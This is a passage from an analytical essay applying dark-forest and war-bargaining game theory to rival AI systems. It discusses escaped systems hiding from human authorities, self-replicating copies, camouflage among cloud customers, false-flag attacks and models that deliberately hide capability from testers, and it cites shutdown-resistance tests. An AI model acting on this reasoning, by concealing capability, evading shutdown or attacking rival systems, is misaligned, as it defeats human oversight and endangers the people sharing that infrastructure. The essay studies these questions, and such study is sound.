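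Distance also raises the limit. Over six later steps, the limit for striking the aggressor is 0.398 if a reply could land in the first step, 0.525 if none could land before the third, and 0.768 if none could land before the fifth. But A can't search its surroundings to establish how soon a reply could land, because the search would miss a well-hidden agent.

Korhonen's and Yu's warnings suggest a different assumption, that a strike may provoke unseen agents but never deters them. Dam shows that if this is true, nobody helps A, and A knows that B attacks only when struck, then A can know that leaving B alone is at least as good as striking. The presence of witnesses is therefore a strong reason to spare a harmless neighbor. But A can't reach the same conclusion about a known aggressor, and the dark forest argument also holds that A can't verify that its neighbor is harmless.

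### A strike that turns an attacker away

Dam gives an example in which striking a harmless neighbor lengthens A's life. Two unseen hostiles are nearby, and each can attack once. The strong one has already located A, and its attack would have a 99% chance of success. The weak one hasn't located A, and its attack would have only a 10% chance. A can't harm either.

If A does neither, the strong hostile attacks A, because that is worth 0.891 to it (a 90% chance that A is still there times a 99% chance of success), while using the attack elsewhere is worth 0.847. If A strikes B, the strike reveals A to the weak hostile, which attacks first. The strong hostile is then less likely to find A still there, so attacking A is worth only 0.803 to it, and it uses its attack elsewhere. A expects to last for 4.87 of the seven steps if it strikes and 1.97 if it does neither.

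Dam calls this displacement. It differs from deterrence because the strong hostile has nothing to fear from A and just has a better use for its attack. The example works only if the other target's worth falls in a narrow range, between 0.803 and 0.891. The strong hostile must also know what A did and anticipate the weak one's attack. Such cases may be very rare, but because of them A can't assume that being seen always counts against a strike.

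### Beliefs under which striking is still best

Dam's theorem does not establish whether to strike, collaborate or do neither. The limit applies to all three, so an argument for peace based only on the known neighbor has the same weakness as an argument for war on the same basis.

Exceeding the limit doesn't make striking a mistake either. The theorem covers every possible belief, including the extreme one in which unseen agents almost certainly destroy A if it strikes and protect it almost perfectly if it doesn't. A's beliefs may be much less extreme. Suppose A is certain that unseen agents will act, so that *w* is 1, but believes they will act the same way whatever A does. Striking the known aggressor is then still at least as good as doing neither. The comparison can reverse only if unseen agents respond to A's choice.

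Dam replies that nothing A has observed can support such confidence, because A can't learn from watching B how strangers would respond to a strike. The same is true of confidence that strangers will punish a strike. A can settle some comparisons in hindsight, but it never sees what the strangers would have done if it had chosen differently.

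## Whether the argument holds for AI systems on one planet

Most of the arguments so far are about civilizations light-years apart. Dam names open networks of autonomous agents as another setting for the strike question, and a few writers go further, predicting a dark forest among superintelligences on Earth.

### Superintelligences that stay small

Albert Wenger, who writes the blog Continuations, predicted in February 2025 that a superintelligence trying to dominate others would stay hidden because it would expect them to attack it. He was arguing against Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had called for something like a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. In Wenger's reading of nuclear history, the world avoided nuclear war because the bomb's secrets leaked to the Soviet Union, which left two powers able to destroy each other. He argued that many superintelligences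 could restrain one another in the same way.

Wenger argues that a superintelligence would stay dark by gathering enough resources to keep working toward its goal, but not enough to be highly visible. Wenger finds this "somewhat reassuring" but admits that the systems might instead gang up on humanity.

The argument combines deterrence, which requires rivals to know about each other, with fear of rivals that may be hidden. The United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other because each knew that the other had the bomb, but a superintelligence can't deter rivals that don't know it exists. It might still hold back for fear of others it can't see, like an attacker worried about Korhonen's witnesses, but its restraint would then depend on a guess about who is watching. *ASI Game Theory*, a short online post, argues that a hostile superintelligence on Earth would fear older ones elsewhere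 in space. Even if those exist, their response could take centuries to arrive.

If every system hides, it is also unclear who would attack. *The dark forest hypothesis is absurd* raises this problem for civilizations in space, since those that hide their capabilities and wait aren't exterminating their neighbors. Lane suggests a possible answer in *Self-Preservation and Information*, which is that if even one civilization believed in the dark forest, all the others would be living in one, whatever they believed. By the same reasoning, a single aggressive AI system could keep the rest quiet if it could find them.

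Searching for a rival's other copies is risky. Readers on the online forum LessWrong objected to A. Nobody's essay on a "silent war" between superintelligences on the grounds that a perfect strike needs scouting, which a rival can detect. In the example of A and B, A knows of three machines that B uses. To be sure of destroying B, A would have to find all the others, and each machine it examined might keep a record of the access. It would be safer for A to search only records it can already read, which is how it first noticed B. But those records would never show a copy on a disconnected hard drive, so this search would be likely to miss some copies.

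### Visible data centers and invisible copies

Wenger's prediction holds only if a system can stay small and still do what it wants. A system that trains a leading model, or runs one for millions of people, needs far too much hardware to stay small. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest site in November 2026 was the New Carlisle data center that Amazon runs for Anthropic, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of power for its computers. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 had about 946 MW. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

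Large AI data centers are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group recognizes them in satellite images by the cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, the rows of backup generators beside it, and, usually, a nearby electrical substation. But the images often don't show whose models are running inside. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%, and sites under 100 MW are harder to find.

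A single copy of a model needs very little by comparison. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. They take up 1.56 terabytes, which would fit on an ordinary hard drive. The chipmaker AMD (2026) ran one copy on eight of its processors. A comparable eight-processor server from NVIDIA (2025) draws about 15 kilowatts. New Carlisle has enough power for roughly 60,000 of those servers, even after an allowance for networking and other equipment.

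| | Approximate power |
|---|---|
| New Carlisle data center | 1,037 MW |
| A thousand copies, each on its own eight-processor server | 15 MW |
| One copy on one such server | 0.015 MW |

Smaller models need even less hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a gaming processor costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier, although the real gap may be longer because developers often tune small models to do well on particular tests. A system could also start from a model whose parameters are public. The best of these have been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026, according to Epoch AI.

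To train a stronger successor or run millions of copies, a system has to use facilities that people can see. A system that hides gives up that growth, which is part of the cost of hiding, *C* in Ou's inequality. A system that runs only a thousand copies could scatter them over many data centers, where the added power use would be hard to notice. The copies would still use somebody's processors, so they would leave traces in bills and usage records. Hiding therefore limits how fast a system can grow, but a hidden system may still be capable, and Wenger's argument is reassuring only if small systems are also fairly harmless.

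### Fast messages in a shared language

Replies between stars can take centuries, but a signal in optical fiber can travel halfway around the Earth and back in about a fifth of a second. Two AI systems could exchange a thousand messages, one after another, in less than four minutes.

Punishment deters more when it comes quickly. An agent that values each year 5% less than the year before would count a punishment 200 years away at about 0.004% of its full size, so the prospect would hardly affect its behavior. It would count a punishment that arrives the same day almost in full. Two systems that share a data center could therefore agree to divide it, with each ready to take back what it had conceded if the other cheated.

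Rival AI systems on one planet could also clear up misunderstandings. Lane argues that tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying whatever the other side did last, fails between civilizations that can't tell what each other's actions or statements mean. One mistake could set off an endless series of reprisals, and asking for an explanation would be dangerous because repeated communication would probably reveal where the civilization was. AI systems that learned from much the same human writing have languages in common, so Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis's argument that two strangers could not develop any meaningful communication does not apply to them. They can also leave messages on a third party's website without revealing where they run.

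Kuusela and Roy's objection does apply to AI systems on Earth. If B writes "I will not attack you", A will understand the sentence and still have no reason to believe it. But on Earth, A and B can build trust in small steps. A could give up one server and wait for B to give up one in return. If each has a hundred servers at stake, neither risks more than 1% of them at a time. They might also be able to read each other's code, which no civilization could do with another.

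All of this depends on the victim being able to respond after a betrayal. If A destroys B, their dealings end and A has no later round to worry about. Short delays also help the attacker, because an attack on Earth could be over before the target notices it, whereas the victim in Korhonen's example had 400 years to arm itself or leave.

On one planet, unseen agents can all respond quickly, so the attacker is exposed to fast responses too. In Dam's model, striking a known aggressor is justified only at lower levels of uncertainty about unseen agents when those agents can respond quickly than when they can't.

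### Shared machines and human authorities

Liu's axiom about finite resources fits Earth better than space. Lane points out that hauling materials from another star would cost more than producing them at home, so civilizations would have little reason to fight over matter. AI systems on Earth already need the same processors and electricity, and one system's gain can be another's immediate loss.

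But when systems share a site, some attacks would also harm the attacker. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the programming-tool company Cursor as users of Colossus 2. OpenAI and Microsoft both use a Microsoft site in Atlanta. If A cut the power to a building to stop B, it would also stop any copies of A inside, along with the work of companies outside the dispute. A would probably prefer to delete B's files, because that would leave the hardware intact. Even then, the owner might shut down the whole site to investigate.

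The owner is one of several human authorities that could see both systems and switch them off, whereas civilizations around different stars have no such authority over them. Ou found that an enforcer need not be very reliable to make waiting the better choice, so a cloud provider working with the police might be enough to deter programs running on its own machines.

Unlike Ou's enforcer, human authorities would shut B down for being an escaped AI system, even if it had never attacked anyone. The danger of exposure gives B a stronger reason to hide, and it gives A a reason not to strike, since an attack attracts attention. Neither could ask a court to enforce an agreement to share the servers, but either could report the other, even if it were much weaker. Lane describes the same threat in space, where a weak civilization could destroy a strong one by broadcasting its location to an even stronger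 one.

The comparison changes if A and B work for people. Two companies can go to court if their systems interfere with each other, but two hostile governments have no reliable authority above them, so their systems would be in much the same position as Liu's civilizations in this respect. Whether each government could see enough of the other's AI project to deter it is a separate question.

### Copies that survive a strike

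A civilization on one planet can lose everything in a single attack, but software can run in many places at once. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on deliberately vulnerable servers and found that they could set up working copies of themselves on other machines. They note that stopping such a system means disabling every copy. According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a system can survive steady removal only if it creates copies faster than others take them down.

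A first strike is meant to avoid that race by removing every copy at once. Suppose A has found all of B's copies and has a 95% chance of disabling each one. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, A has a 36% chance of eliminating twenty copies and less than a 1% chance of eliminating a hundred. However, identical copies have identical weaknesses, so a method that works on one may work on all. At the other extreme, if the attempts all succeed or fail together, A has a 95% chance of eliminating every copy, however many there are.

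The surviving copies give B a second-strike capability only if they can harm A and have a reason to do so. Arbel and colleagues note that a copy's goals might be indexical, meaning that they refer to that copy alone. A copy that wants only to keep itself running would not care what happened to the others. They cite tests in which OpenAI's model o3 resisted less when researchers asked it to allow "the machine" to be shut down instead of "yourself". In other tests, researchers told a model that the computer held its only copy. Arbel and colleagues conclude that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. Resisting shutdown is still very different from avenging a copy that is already gone, but a survivor with no loyalty to other copies might attack A because it expected to be next.

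Reliable retaliation would greatly change the strike game. In the earlier version, if *h* is the probability that the rival holds, holding was worth 10*h* and striking was worth 4 + 4*h*, so holding was better only if *h* was above 2/3.

Now suppose that A and B play this game and that surviving copies always retaliate, leaving a striker with 2 whatever the rival does. Holding is still worth 10*h*, but striking is worth only 2. Holding is therefore at least as good as striking once *h* reaches 0.2, so a system that thinks its rival is 80% likely to attack does no worse by holding.

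Retaliation need not be certain to have much of this effect. Let *r* be the probability that it happens. Striking is then worth (1 − *r*)(4 + 4*h*) + 2*r*, and holding is at least as good if

*h* ≥ (4 − 2*r*) / (6 + 4*r*).

| Probability of retaliation (*r*) | Lowest *h* at which holding is as good as striking |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.20 |

The risk-dominant outcome changes from war to peace as *r* rises above one quarter. Copies also help a system that holds and is attacked. If its surviving copies are worth at least 2 to it and retaliation is certain, holding is at least as good as striking, even against a rival that is sure to attack.

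Copies may also help a system deter a rival without revealing anything. Software is easy to copy, so once A has found B, A should suspect that more copies of B exist elsewhere, even if B has never threatened it.

### Growth, camouflage and anonymous attacks

Other features of Earth make a strike more tempting. Ou's objection to the premise of sudden growth is weaker here, because AI hardware grows very quickly, even if not instantly. The size of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that pace, a system one-fifth the size of its rival would catch up in just under 13 months if the rival did not grow. An individual system might grow faster by renting existing machines or using its own more efficiently.

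Rapid growth may make A want to strike B while B is small. It also gives A less time to find B's copies and gives B more places to put them.

Hiding is easy because AI systems can blend in with ordinary customers. Suppose a provider runs a million jobs, ten of which are B's, and A has a test that catches 99% of B's jobs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The test would flag about ten of B's jobs and a thousand others, so only about 1% of the flagged jobs would be B's. If A attacked every flagged job, it would mostly hit human customers, who would complain.

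The same camouflage protects rivals that A hasn't noticed, so A could be attacked by systems it could not have found in advance. It may also prevent B's copies from identifying their attacker, which could undo much of the protection that the copies provide. If some of B's copies have a 90% chance of surviving but only a 20% chance of then identifying A, the probability of retaliation is at most 18%. By the formula above, the rival must then hold with a probability of at least 54% for holding to be as good as striking, which makes war risk-dominant again. The survivors might also blame the wrong system, or A might leave evidence pointing to a third system to start a fight between the other two.

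### The trading bots of Ethereum

Programs already prey on transactions they detect on Ethereum, a public ledger that records payments and runs small programs called smart contracts. Before a new transaction enters the ledger, it normally waits in a pool that anyone can watch. *Ethereum is a Dark Forest*, which Dan Robinson and Georgios Konstantopoulos of the investment firm Paradigm first published in August 2020, describes an attempt to move some money without the programs watching the pool intercepting it.

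Somebody had accidentally sent tokens worth about $12,000 to a contract from which anyone could withdraw them. After about eight hours, nobody had taken them. Robinson wanted to return them to their owner, but a withdrawal would have to pass through the pool. Some bots there copy any profitable transaction they find, replace the recipient's address with their own, and get their version into the ledger first.

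With help from several engineers, Robinson and Konstantopoulos tried to disguise the withdrawal by splitting it into two transactions. The second would work only after the first had activated it, and both were supposed to enter the ledger in the same block, a batch of transactions. After several failed attempts they rushed, and the second transaction ended up in a later block. Someone else took the money within seconds of that transaction reaching the pool.

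*Frontrunner Jones and the Raiders of the Dark Forest* (2021), an empirical study of such attacks on Ethereum, describes other attackers who monitor the pool continuously and try to displace or suppress their victims' transactions.

Paradigm advised finding a miner, one of the operators who then assembled Ethereum's blocks, to include the transaction directly without showing it to the pool. Validators replaced miners in 2022, and private channels that also bypass the pool are now widely available. Users of these channels hide their transactions from the bots by trusting whoever runs the channel. AI systems on Earth might have a similar intermediary, which Liu's civilizations lack.

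The case resembles the dark forest in that unknown bots attack almost as soon as a target is exposed. It also shows that something can be safe in plain sight until somebody moves it. But the bots take the money for profit, and they would be in no danger if they left it alone. Their victims lose one transaction and survive, and they have no comparable attack to make in return. The case is good evidence that being seen is dangerous, but because neither side attacks out of fear of what the other will do, it is poor evidence that rival AI systems would fall into a Hobbesian trap.

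## Hidden capabilities as a cause of war

In the strike games so far, each side could only attack or hold. AI systems that share a planet and a language can also make a deal, so we need to explain why they would fight instead. Suppose A and B both want the same hundred servers, and a fight would wreck twenty of them. They could instead agree on roughly the division they expect a fight to produce, and also share the twenty servers it would have wrecked.

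In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight. Leaders know beforehand that a war will bring losses, so some settlement should leave both sides better off. Fearon argues that several standard explanations of war don't show what prevents the two sides from reaching such a settlement. One of these explanations is that no authority stands above states, which is also the third premise of the dark forest argument. The lack of an authority explains why a state is free to attack, but not why it would choose war over a settlement that leaves it better off.

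Fearon found two convincing explanations for war. One is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side would later gain by breaking it. The other is private information about strength or willingness to fight, combined with a reason to misrepresent it.

### The range of possible deals

Let the whole prize be worth 1, and let *p* be the probability that A would win a war and take all of it. War reduces A's payoff by *a* and B's by *b*, so it is worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B.

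In a peaceful deal, A gets a share *x* and B gets 1 − *x*. A prefers the deal to war if *x* is greater than *p* − *a*. B prefers it if 1 − *x* is greater than 1 − *p* − *b*, which means that *x* must be less than *p* + *b*. Both therefore prefer peace whenever *x* lies between

*p* − *a* and *p* + *b*.

This is the bargaining range, and its width, *a* + *b*, is the total cost of the war. If A is stronger, it can demand more, but it still has no reason to fight. In Fearon's example, two people can share $100 if they agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each at least $31.

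The result assumes that the two sides can divide the prize and that neither enjoys gambling for high stakes. Servers are easy to divide, by machine or by the hour. For prizes that are harder to split, Fearon suggests side payments or lotteries. Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

Both sides' costs of fighting must also be positive. This condition fails for Dam's hostiles, which gain from the attack itself. If fighting were worth an extra 0.3 to A and cost B only 0.1, no division would satisfy both.

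### How much A should demand

Now suppose that war costs each side 0.1, and that B may be weak or strong. B knows which it is, but A doesn't.

| | A's chance of winning | A's share in deals both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak B** | 0.7 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| **Strong B** | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or fights. If B would do equally well either way, it accepts. Both a weak B and a strong B accept a demand of 0.4. A weak B also accepts 0.8, but a strong B fights, which leaves A with 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.

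Let *w* be the probability A gives to B being weak. The higher demand is better for A if

0.8*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*) > 0.4,

which means that *w* must be above 1/3. At even odds, the higher demand is worth 0.5 to A and the lower one 0.4. A therefore demands 0.8, and war follows half the time. A has made no error of reasoning, although whenever war comes it would have done better to demand 0.4. Fearon shows more generally that if A can't learn B's private information and A's own costs aren't too high, A's best demand carries some risk of war.

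In this kind of example, A risks war when *w* is above

(*a* + *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *g*),

where *g* is the difference between A's chances of beating the two types.

| Cost of war to each side | Difference between the types (*g*) | A risks war if *w* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.67 |

At even odds, A makes the safe demand in the last two rows, because war is very destructive in one and B's strength hardly matters in the other. AI systems could be closer to the first row, because a war may destroy little that A wants if A can delete B's files and keep the hardware.

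### Why B's word is worth nothing

B could try to prevent the war by telling A that it is strong. But if A believed this and lowered its demand to 0.4, a weak B could also claim to be strong and get 0.6 instead of 0.2. A therefore learns nothing from the announcement. Fearon proves that if B loses nothing by making an announcement and A doesn't choose its demand at random, A demands the same amount whatever B says.

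On July 21, 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia couldn't tolerate Austria-Hungary taking military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave such warnings little weight because they knew Russia had a reason to bluff. Their foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg."

A signal that requires a larger sacrifice might work, but only if a strong B loses much less by sending it than a weak B does. If A splits the savings from peace evenly once it knows B's type, a strong B gets 0.7 and a weak B gets 0.3. Since a strong B could get 0.6 by fighting, it would give up at most 0.1 to convince A. A weak B would give up as much as 0.4 to pass for strong. B therefore can't prove its strength by destroying some of its own servers, because a weak B would be willing to destroy more.

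States often use signals that raise the risk of war, such as mobilizing troops, because a weak state is more afraid to send them. Fearon notes that these signals can make war more likely overall.

A state may also have reasons to hide its strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. The two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to about 150 percent. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew more about the quality of its own army. The Russians would have had no reason to believe a mere announcement of Japan's strength, and Fearon argues that explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to succeed.

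Talk should be more useful when both sides want peace and need only reassurance, as in the first game between A and B. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) describes situations in which two states can't reassure each other by communicating, although Fearon thought they easily could. In the paper's model, two countries would cooperate if they knew that defense had the advantage, but each would attack if it knew that offense did. Each gets a slightly inaccurate reading of which has the advantage.

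A country attacks if its reading clearly favors offense. A country whose reading is slightly more favorable to cooperation may fear that the other's reading was worse, so it attacks too. The same fear leads countries with even more favorable readings to attack, until no reading is good enough for cooperation. Letting one country send a message doesn't help if it must choose the message from a finite list.

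The result holds only if attacking is not too risky compared with cooperating. In Acharya and Ramsay's simplest example, war must be risk-dominant, as it was between the two civilizations but not between A and B.

### Proof and silence

In September 1862, during the American Civil War, the Union commander John Wilder held Munfordville, Kentucky, against a Confederate attack. A much larger Confederate force of about 24,000 then arrived and demanded his surrender. Wilder had already heard such claims and refused to give up without seeing the army. A Confederate general took him along the lines and let him count the artillery, and Wilder surrendered. Lindsey (2015) uses the case in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* to show that an army can sometimes prove its strength while losing almost nothing.

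If every AI system can prove its strength without drawback, even those that stay silent reveal it. Suppose that B has 100, 200, 300 or 400 copies, with equal probability, and can prove the number. If A took silence to mean the average, 250, a B with 300 or 400 copies would prove it. A would then take silence to mean 100 or 200, an average of 150, so a B with 200 would prove it too. Only a B with 100 copies has nothing to gain from proof, so A can infer from silence that B has 100. This is the unravelling argument, for which Hammond and colleagues cite 1981 papers by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom.

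In the bargaining example, a strong B proves its strength and A demands 0.4. A silent B must be weak, so A demands 0.8 and B accepts. There is no war in either case. A strong B gets 0.6, the same as it would have got by fighting, so it gains nothing unless A shares some of the savings from peace.

The argument fails if A thinks a strong B might be unable to prove its strength. If half of all strong Bs are unable to, a silent B is weak with probability 2/3, so A still demands 0.8, and war follows a quarter of the time. Lindsey adds that B may refuse to prove its strength if doing so would help A fight it.

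### Strength as a secret choice

So far, B's strength has been fixed from the start. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, let two states decide how much to invest in their militaries before they bargain. Neither has any private information at first. Meirowitz and Sartori find that, in a large class of models, states have an incentive to keep each other guessing about their exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

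A simple extension of the example shows how that can happen. Suppose B starts out weak but can secretly become strong at a cost of 0.1. If A were sure B had armed, it would demand only 0.4. A weak B would get the same deal, so B could have saved the 0.1. If A were sure B had not armed, it would demand 0.8, and B would do better by arming and fighting, which would leave it with 0.5 instead of 0.2.

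Neither belief can last, so both sides have to act unpredictably. In equilibrium, B arms two-thirds of the time, which makes A's two demands equally good for A. A makes the higher demand a quarter of the time, so B does equally well whether or not it arms. They go to war one time in six.

If arming cost 0.2, A would make the higher demand half the time and war would be twice as likely. B stops arming altogether only when it costs more than 0.4, and the wars then end. War is also more likely when it is less destructive. If fighting cost each side 0.05, war would break out one time in five. Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues report similar effects in a later model of outside intervention, where making arms more expensive or war less destructive can backfire.

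Lindsey reports that Meirowitz and Sartori also found that states able to reveal their strength perfectly can reach a peaceful equilibrium. In the example, B would always arm and prove it. That would end the wars, but A and B together would lose as much as before, because B would pay for arms every time.

An AI system could easily make such a choice in secret. B could rent servers under several names or start new copies overnight, and A would have no weapons factory to watch.

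### From states to AI systems

The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's causes of war to states racing to build superintelligence and gives more weight to the commitment problem. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model to humanity and AI systems with roughly human-level power. The model would be little use for far stronger systems, which could win with almost no losses.

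Goldstein argues that humans and AI systems would be unusually likely to disagree about who would win a war between them. There is no obvious way to turn an AI system's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of victory. Nobody has fought such a war before, and it might be over access to information or control of the internet instead of territory. People can't easily predict how an AI system will approach a task, and it may behave differently outside test conditions. Humans and AI systems also have different physical vulnerabilities and make decisions at very different speeds.

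These difficulties needn't cause war if both sides are equally uncertain and agree on each side's odds of winning. But Goldstein expects humans and AI systems to analyze evidence differently. People who see AI as a docile servant may also be certain they would win, which would leave little room for a bargain.

Some of these reasons are weaker when both rivals are AI systems. A and B are both software and both fast, and they may interpret evidence in similar ways if they learned from similar data. But they would still have no past wars to learn from, and a test score would still be weak evidence of who would win.

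Hammond and colleagues argue that better AI may not prevent failed bargains, because these result from conflicting incentives rather than a lack of ability. The worked example supports this, since a more intelligent A with the same information would make the same demand.

In their series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) set out conditions under which technical research could help prevent conflict between AGIs. In one post, "When would AGIs engage in conflict?", they argue that highly capable AGIs might still fail to avoid a conflict that is costly to them. They also warn that a conflict could be costly to people but not to the AGIs, in which case the AGIs might have no bargaining range.

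### Could AI systems prove their strength?

AI systems may have ways to prove claims that states lack. Hammond and colleagues suggest that machine-readable code, cryptography and tools for interpreting a model's internal workings could help AI systems verify private information, perhaps with conditions on what they disclose. But much of this work is still theoretical. *Demonstrating Restraint* lists verification as an open technical problem for countries that want to show each other that their AI systems have certain properties.

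A could test B's computing power simply by giving it a new problem that takes a known amount of computing to solve and timing the answer. A fast answer would show that B had at least that much computing power available, though B might have rented it for an hour. It would be little evidence of whether B could break into A's servers. B could prove that it could by breaking into one, but A would then know which weakness to fix. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes a similar problem in trade, where a buyer who inspects information to judge its value no longer needs to pay for it.

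Tests are also much better at proving strength than weakness. B can show that it can solve a problem by solving it, but a failure might be deliberate. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models humans who test an AI system and would halt it if they knew it was highly capable. Let *V* be the value to the system of continuing, and let *η* be the probability that the test detects concealment. Hiding is worthwhile if the system gives up less than (1 − *η*)*V* to do it. If *V* is 10 and the test detects concealment 30% of the time, hiding is worthwhile if the system gives up less than 7.

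If highly capable systems are also not too common, Mohseni shows that all of them hide their capability, whatever their goals, in every equilibrium where nobody acts at random. The test then provides no information about capability, and concealment isn't evidence of misalignment. The unravelling argument doesn't help here because a weak system can't prove that it isn't a strong one hiding its capability.

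Rapid growth could also make a proof outdated. At the growth rate Epoch AI estimates, the capacity to run AI agents more than doubles in six months. A state might need months to arrange another inspection, but A and B could repeat a computing test every day. Sudden gains in skill are therefore a stronger objection than gradual growth. Goldstein cites research in which language models trained with more computing power abruptly became able to do tasks they previously couldn't do at all. A daily test would miss such a gain if it measured the wrong skill.

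For now, it seems doubtful that rival AI systems could prove their capabilities to each other well enough to reach a bargain. They could plausibly prove how much computing power they have, but a bargain depends on who would win a war, and that can't be determined from code or test scores.

B may not know its own strength either. If both sides consider B equally likely to be weak or strong, both put A's chance of winning at 0.5. The bargaining range is then 0.4 to 0.6, so A demands 0.6 and B accepts. This avoids the war that would have occurred half the time if B had privately known its strength.

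Overconfidence is more dangerous. A deal is possible only if the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 1 + *a* + *b*, or 1.2 in the example. If A and B each expect to win with a probability of 0.7, the total is 1.4 and no deal is acceptable to both. Perfectly rational rivals would realize that they can't both be right and would revise their estimates. But an AI system that has never fought a rival may trust its own estimate too much. A test that both sides watch could correct B's view of itself as well as A's view of B, if the test is enough like a real fight.

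## When to hide a capability and when to show it

Even if B could prove its strength to A, the proof might help A defend itself. Suppose B is strong only because it knows of a flaw in the software that guards A's servers. While the flaw is secret, B has a 0.7 chance of winning a war for the whole prize, again worth 1. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting, so war is worth 0.6 to B. If B proves that it can get in, A repairs the flaw, and B's chance of winning falls to 0.4. War is then worth only 0.3 to B, so A can avoid it by offering B a deal worth 0.3. B does better by staying silent and fighting if A demands too much.

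A more generous offer from A wouldn't solve the problem. After the repair, A could get 0.5 by fighting, so it would leave B at most 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 B gets from a war before the repair. Both would gain if A could promise not to repair the flaw. They could then split the prize, with 0.7 for B and 0.3 for A, whereas war gives A only 0.2. But once A knew about the flaw, it would gain by repairing it, so B has no reason to trust the promise.

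The result depends on how much B's chance of winning falls when it shows what it can do. If it falls by *d* and the two systems split the savings from peace evenly, B gets a deal worth 0.7 − *d*. Showing is then better than fighting only if *d* is less than 0.1.

### Uniqueness and countermeasures

Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, study this trade-off between states. They focus on "clandestine" capabilities, which rely on secrecy to work. In an earlier essay, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), they contrast these with a new tank, which still works after the enemy learns about it. The essay's title refers to *Dr. Strangelove*, a film in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks it, but hasn't yet told anyone.

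Green and Long argue that a state should hide a capability if it is the state's only means of doing something and the rival could easily block it. The state can show a capability if it has others like it and the rival would be slow to respond. The choice is harder to judge when the capability is unique but the rival would be slow to respond, or when the state has others like it but the rival could easily block it.

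According to East German intelligence, the United States developed a program called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, and the Americans kept the program secret. In 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defense communications, which proved that the Soviets were lying about the incident. The United States had other ways to listen, and changing the Soviet procedures and encryption would have been expensive.

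Green and Long's main case is the American effort to track Soviet missile submarines, which Long described in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), an International Security podcast episode. In the 1960s, the United States guarded the secret closely because tracking gave it a warning of war that it could hardly get any other way, and because it expected the Soviets to respond easily if they found out. A spy ring led by John Walker of the US Navy told the Soviets anyway. They built missiles with a much longer range and kept their submarines near home, where they could protect them. The United States needed years to recover some of what it had lost.

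By the 1980s, American officials were confident that the Soviets would struggle to build truly quiet submarines, and they openly discussed in Congress the US ability to track Soviet submarines. One former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets a mountain too high to climb.

According to the abstract of *Conceal or Reveal*, this case confirms the two predictions. The Soviet response to Walker's information is good evidence that the Americans were right to fear countermeasures. It is harder to tell how much the later openness achieved. Walker had already given away the earlier capability, so the Americans may have had less secrecy left to protect.

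The same two questions separate the capabilities that A and B might have.

| What B has | Could B replace it? | What A could do once it knew |
|---|---|---|
| One undisclosed flaw in A's software | No | Repair the flaw, perhaps within hours |
| Many such flaws | Yes | Repair the one it has seen and look for others |
| A large computing capacity | Partly | Try to build or rent as much |
| Many copies in many places | Yes | Search for the copies |

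If B knows of only one flaw, it should usually hide it. It can safely show its computing capacity, because A can't disable a thousand processors just by knowing about them. It can also prove that it has many copies, as long as it doesn't reveal where they are. If B knows of many flaws, it could show A one and keep the rest hidden, but A may suspect that there are no others.

The value of disclosure also depends on timing. Long argues that a state gains little by revealing a clandestine capability in a crisis unless it can make the resulting concession permanent. Otherwise the rival backs down, fixes its weaknesses and reopens the dispute two years later, though with software this could take two days. Jensen, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, sees more use for disclosure in crises, for example as a substitute for military action or to compensate for weakness on the battlefield.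 Green and Long see its main value in peacetime, when it can influence what a rival decides to build.

### Showing the effect and hiding the method

B might be able to show A what it can do without showing how. For instance, it could leave a harmless file in A's most protected storage. A would know that B had got in, but it would still have to find out how.

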